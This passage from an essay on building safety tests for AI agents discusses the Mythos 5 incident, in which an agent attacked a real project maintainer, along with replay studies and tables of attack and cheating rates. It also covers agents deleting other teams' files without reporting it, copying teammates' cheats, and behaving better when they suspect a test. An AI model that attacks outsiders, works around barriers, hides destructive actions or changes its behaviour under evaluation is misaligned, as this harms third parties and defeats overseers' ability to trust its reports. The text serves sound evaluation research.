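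These failures occurred in evaluations and internal work, not in customer use, and hacking was part of the assigned task in the July exercise. In its assessment of four other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic judges such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That is plausible for attacks on strangers, but less reassuring about Claude's tendency to work around a barrier to finish a job, which it also showed on ordinary tasks.

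### Replaying a natural failure

UK AISI's researchers then used the July run much as a tester uses a seed task. They took the harness's summary of the session from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue from it. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of every tool call.

These replays added reasons to stop, whereas an ordinary variant adds a danger, to see whether the agent would stop. The researchers wrote 16 clarifications indicating, in various ways, that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.

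With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or preparations for it in all 25 runs. Adding a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of 4 to 30 percent.

An explicit prohibition greatly changed what Mythos 5 did, but evidence about the victim made no visible difference. Unlike Mythos 5, the later Anthropic model Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it identified the scenario as a possible test.

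A test that only asks the refund agent whether it may pay $250 without approval could pass an agent that then makes the payment. Five other models also attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. For three of them, this gap between answers and actions almost disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends on the question.

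Anthropic got a similar result when it edited the transcript of a different incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still took offensive actions.

The UK replays all began when the attack was under way, so they don't show whether the same clarifications would have worked at the start of the exercise, before the agent had spent hours on its plan.

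### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

UK AISI also generated 100 simulated scenarios with the same basic situation. Each gave the agent a summary of earlier failed attempts and a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
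|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might do worse where an attack was easier. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up because it could not get past the checks for creating an email or GitHub account. A suite that reported only the unsafe-run rate would not distinguish this from restraint.

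The results also roughly match the July incident, in which Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs and the other models in 1 of 79. But this is weak evidence that the scenarios predict failures in use, because their designers already knew about the incident. A fair test would use incidents that happen after the scenarios were designed.

### Ordinary tasks without an attacker

Other testers have started with everyday work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The testers gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as handling refunds under a company's policy. The users were honest and no document contained an attack. The danger was that the agents could see more data than they needed, because the testers did not filter what the tools returned.

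In one task, the agent had to prepare two new employees for their jobs using files from the people they were replacing. It had to pass on the useful information but leave out the sensitive data. Other tasks tested whether the agent sent information to the wrong audience, broke a data-handling policy, collected more than it needed, or looked in places outside the task.

None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. As in AgentS4D, agents often completed the job but mishandled data in the process, though here nobody had told them to mishandle it.

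Baek and colleagues marked a rule "not applicable" when the agent never met the relevant risk, for example because it never sent the email that might have leaked someone's health information. They left these cases out of the safety score and tracked how often they occurred.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent.

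Cheating here includes crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan also has a prompt-injection benchmark. If the same models ranked very differently on that benchmark and the cheating one, a team could not use injection results to judge how an agent behaves when it works unsupervised on a difficult task.

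*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) builds similar temptations into multi-step tasks, such as the chance to skip a verification step or tamper with the function that scores the result. Some tasks form a chain, which lets testers see how agents behave over longer jobs.

When several agents work together, one agent's natural failure can become another's risk. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, which had no earlier work to copy. The rate was 94 percent among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat. When these agents then worked on a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents who had seen no cheat.

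### Which operators could have produced these failures

Testers could recreate most of these failures by changing a seed task, but they would need operators other than those that insert hostile text.

| Natural failure | What set it off | Change to a seed task that could recreate it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude gets around a token or a fee | The permitted route is closed | Close the permitted route and leave an improper one open |
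| Mythos 5 attacks an outside project | The exercise has no apparent solution | Remove the solution and leave outsiders within reach |
| An agent deletes another team's file | The agent has to free space in shared storage | Put other people's files among those the agent can delete |
| An agent discloses private data | The same files hold useful and sensitive information | Add sensitive records to the files the task needs |
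| An agent copies a cheat | A teammate's cheat is in the shared record | Add a cheat to the record |

AgentS4D's six strategies all describe ways an attacker's text can influence the agent, so none of them would produce these rows. SEFZ comes closer because its requests can imply that a required step is unnecessary, but it changes what the user says and does not include the obstacle.

The earlier check for broken variants keeps only tasks that an agent can finish, so it would have thrown out the unsolvable July exercise. A suite should therefore include some deliberately impossible tasks, with a completion test that the agent passes by stopping and explaining why.

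The refund shop could easily write a test in which nobody wants anything improper. An honest customer is owed $180, the manager doesn't answer, and an old email in the inbox contains the manager's approval code. The agent should tell the customer that the refund is waiting for approval rather than use the code, which would be unsafe.

Another useful operator would delete a sentence that sets limits. The PyTorchKR summary reports that Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the October failures if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary. It adds that ambiguous tasks arise every day in real use. A tester could run each task with and without such a sentence to see how much the agent's good behavior depends on explicit limits.

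All these operators are easy to think of after reading about an incident, but a suite's developers might not have thought of them beforehand.

### When the agent suspects a test

Even a variant that recreates the right conditions can produce the wrong result if it looks like a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

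This weakens safe results, because an agent may behave well only when it suspects that someone is checking. If the refund agent had the same rate of suspicion and was safe in all 300 runs of a suite, only about 12 of those runs would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper 95 percent bound on the unsafe-run rate is 1 percent after 300 safe runs, but 22 percent after 12.

Unsafe results can also overstate how often an agent would act unsafely in real use. An agent that treats the customers and the money as invented might do things it would not do to real people. In 89 percent of runs on UK AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly identified the tool results as fabricated. Its 32 percent attack rate may therefore be higher than its rate against real targets.

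The two errors don't deserve equal weight, though. In July, Mythos 5 repeatedly described a real project maintainer as simulated, often on very poor evidence. When the researchers later asked whether the maintainer was real, 90 percent of its answers cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, which many human programmers also keep. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They recommend treating unsafe behavior as important evidence even when the agent says it is in a simulation. They are right, because an agent that can convince itself of this during a test can do the same in real use.

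A model can also consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

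One way to find out is to tell an agent that it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes. In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that tempted the agent to cheat and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent.

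Fable 5.2 also cheated close to 0 percent of the time in almost every environment of peralice's own benchmark, where the temptations were planted. But it cheated on a programming task from another benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. This is the most direct evidence here that an agent can avoid planted temptations and still exploit accidental flaws. The evidence comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

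Rates also differ between suites that seem to measure the same thing. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated roughly 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 roughly 30 percent. On Gray Swan's scenarios, both models scored 4.1 percent, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

The shop can run its own variants with and without a line telling the agent that it is being tested. If unsafe runs drop sharply when the line is present, the agent behaves better when it knows it is being tested, so its ordinary score depends on how well the tests are disguised. If unsafe runs don't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may ignore the line or may have already recognized the test.

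Tests built from real sessions should be harder to recognize as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a September 2026 document in which OpenAI tries to forecast misaligned behavior by simulating its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. In real internal traffic, OpenAI found talk of being in a simulation only 0.76 percent of the time. The refund shop could do something similar by copying real inboxes, replacing the customers' details, and changing one thing in each.

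### Checking a suite against real incidents

The figures given earlier for AgentS4D, VERA and EvoRiskBench come from cases that each team had built, so they can't show how many real incidents those suites would have caught. A back-test could measure this:

1. Freeze the suite, including its checkers.
2. Collect incidents that its authors did not know about, preferably ones that happened after the freeze.
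3. Have someone who has not seen the suite write down, for each incident, which boundary the agent crossed and under what conditions.
4. Run the suite on the version of the agent involved in each incident, or the closest available one.
5. Count an incident as exposed if the agent crosses the same boundary under similar conditions in at least one variant.

Step 4 takes a lot of resources, but having a panel read the variants and guess is a poor substitute. In Luong and Sanyal's study, a model's predictions about which faults a suite would expose were no better than chance. The definition of "similar conditions" also needs to be strict. If any leaked file counts as a match for any other, a large suite will appear to have exposed almost everything.

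If the suite exposes 11 of 20 incidents, its detection rate is 55 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 34 to 74 percent. This interval is too wide to tell whether the suite exposes most incidents or only a third. If it exposed 55 of 100, the interval would still run from 45 to 64 percent.

For comparison, the tester should also run the unmodified seed tasks just as many times, since they may expose some of the same incidents. If the seed tasks expose 7 of the 11 incidents, planting risks added only 4.

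Finding enough incidents is possible but awkward. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, taken from GitHub issues, Hacker News and the forum LessWrong, but nobody has verified the events. A language model sorted the reports into categories, sometimes placing one report in several. It put 43 percent under overeagerness, 17 percent under destructive actions and 7 percent under unauthorized access.

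Most people who post on those sites are programmers, so the sites likely contain far more reports of failures by coding agents than by refund agents. Users also notice a deleted folder more readily than a private record sent to the wrong person. None of the listed categories covers attacks by outsiders, and a victim of a prompt injection may never learn why the agent misbehaved. A back-test on these reports would therefore probably undervalue a suite that is good at exposing leaks and injections.

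Most of the reports are also minor. Only 121 of them, or 3.4 percent, are rated severe in the collection, so a random sample of 20 would usually contain one severe incident or none. A tester who cares about severe harm should sample the severe reports separately and give a separate result.

Developers can search their own records, but these searches can miss incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, including a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four cases and no others as severe.

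Even this search looked for signs of internet access, so it would be a poor way to find an agent that misused a company's internal database. A back-test should therefore draw on several sources and report results for each, because a single detection rate would mix failures of the suite with gaps in the records.

### Why plant attacks at all

The shop should keep testing with hostile emails, as well as obstacles and honest mistakes, because records of ordinary use, such as these incidents, provide little evidence about rare conditions. If one email in 50,000 contains a hostile instruction and the shop receives 1,000 emails a day, a hostile one arrives about every 50 days. The shop would need around four years to see 30 of them, but it can plant 30 in an afternoon.

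What planting cannot supply is how often the condition occurs. The number of unsafe runs in use is

unsafe runs = number of emails × Σ (share of emails with condition c × unsafe-run rate under c)

Running a suite gives an estimate of the unsafe-run rate under each condition, and the shop's logs give one of the share of emails with that condition. The table uses invented figures for two conditions.

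| Condition | Share of emails | Unsafe-run rate | Unsafe runs per million emails | Loss per unsafe run | Loss per million emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instruction | 1 in 50,000 | 30% | 6 | $900 | $5,400 |
| Two similar orders | 1 in 200 | 1% | 50 | $60 | $3,000 |

Confusing two orders looks like a minor problem from the suite's rates alone, but in use it happens eight times as often as a successful attack. Someone who read only the logs would see mostly confused orders, even though the attacks cost more.

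Attackers also do more of what works. If fraudsters learned that the refund agent obeys hidden instructions and sent ten times as many, the expected loss would rise to $54,000 per million emails, and the shop could not have predicted the rise from its earlier records.
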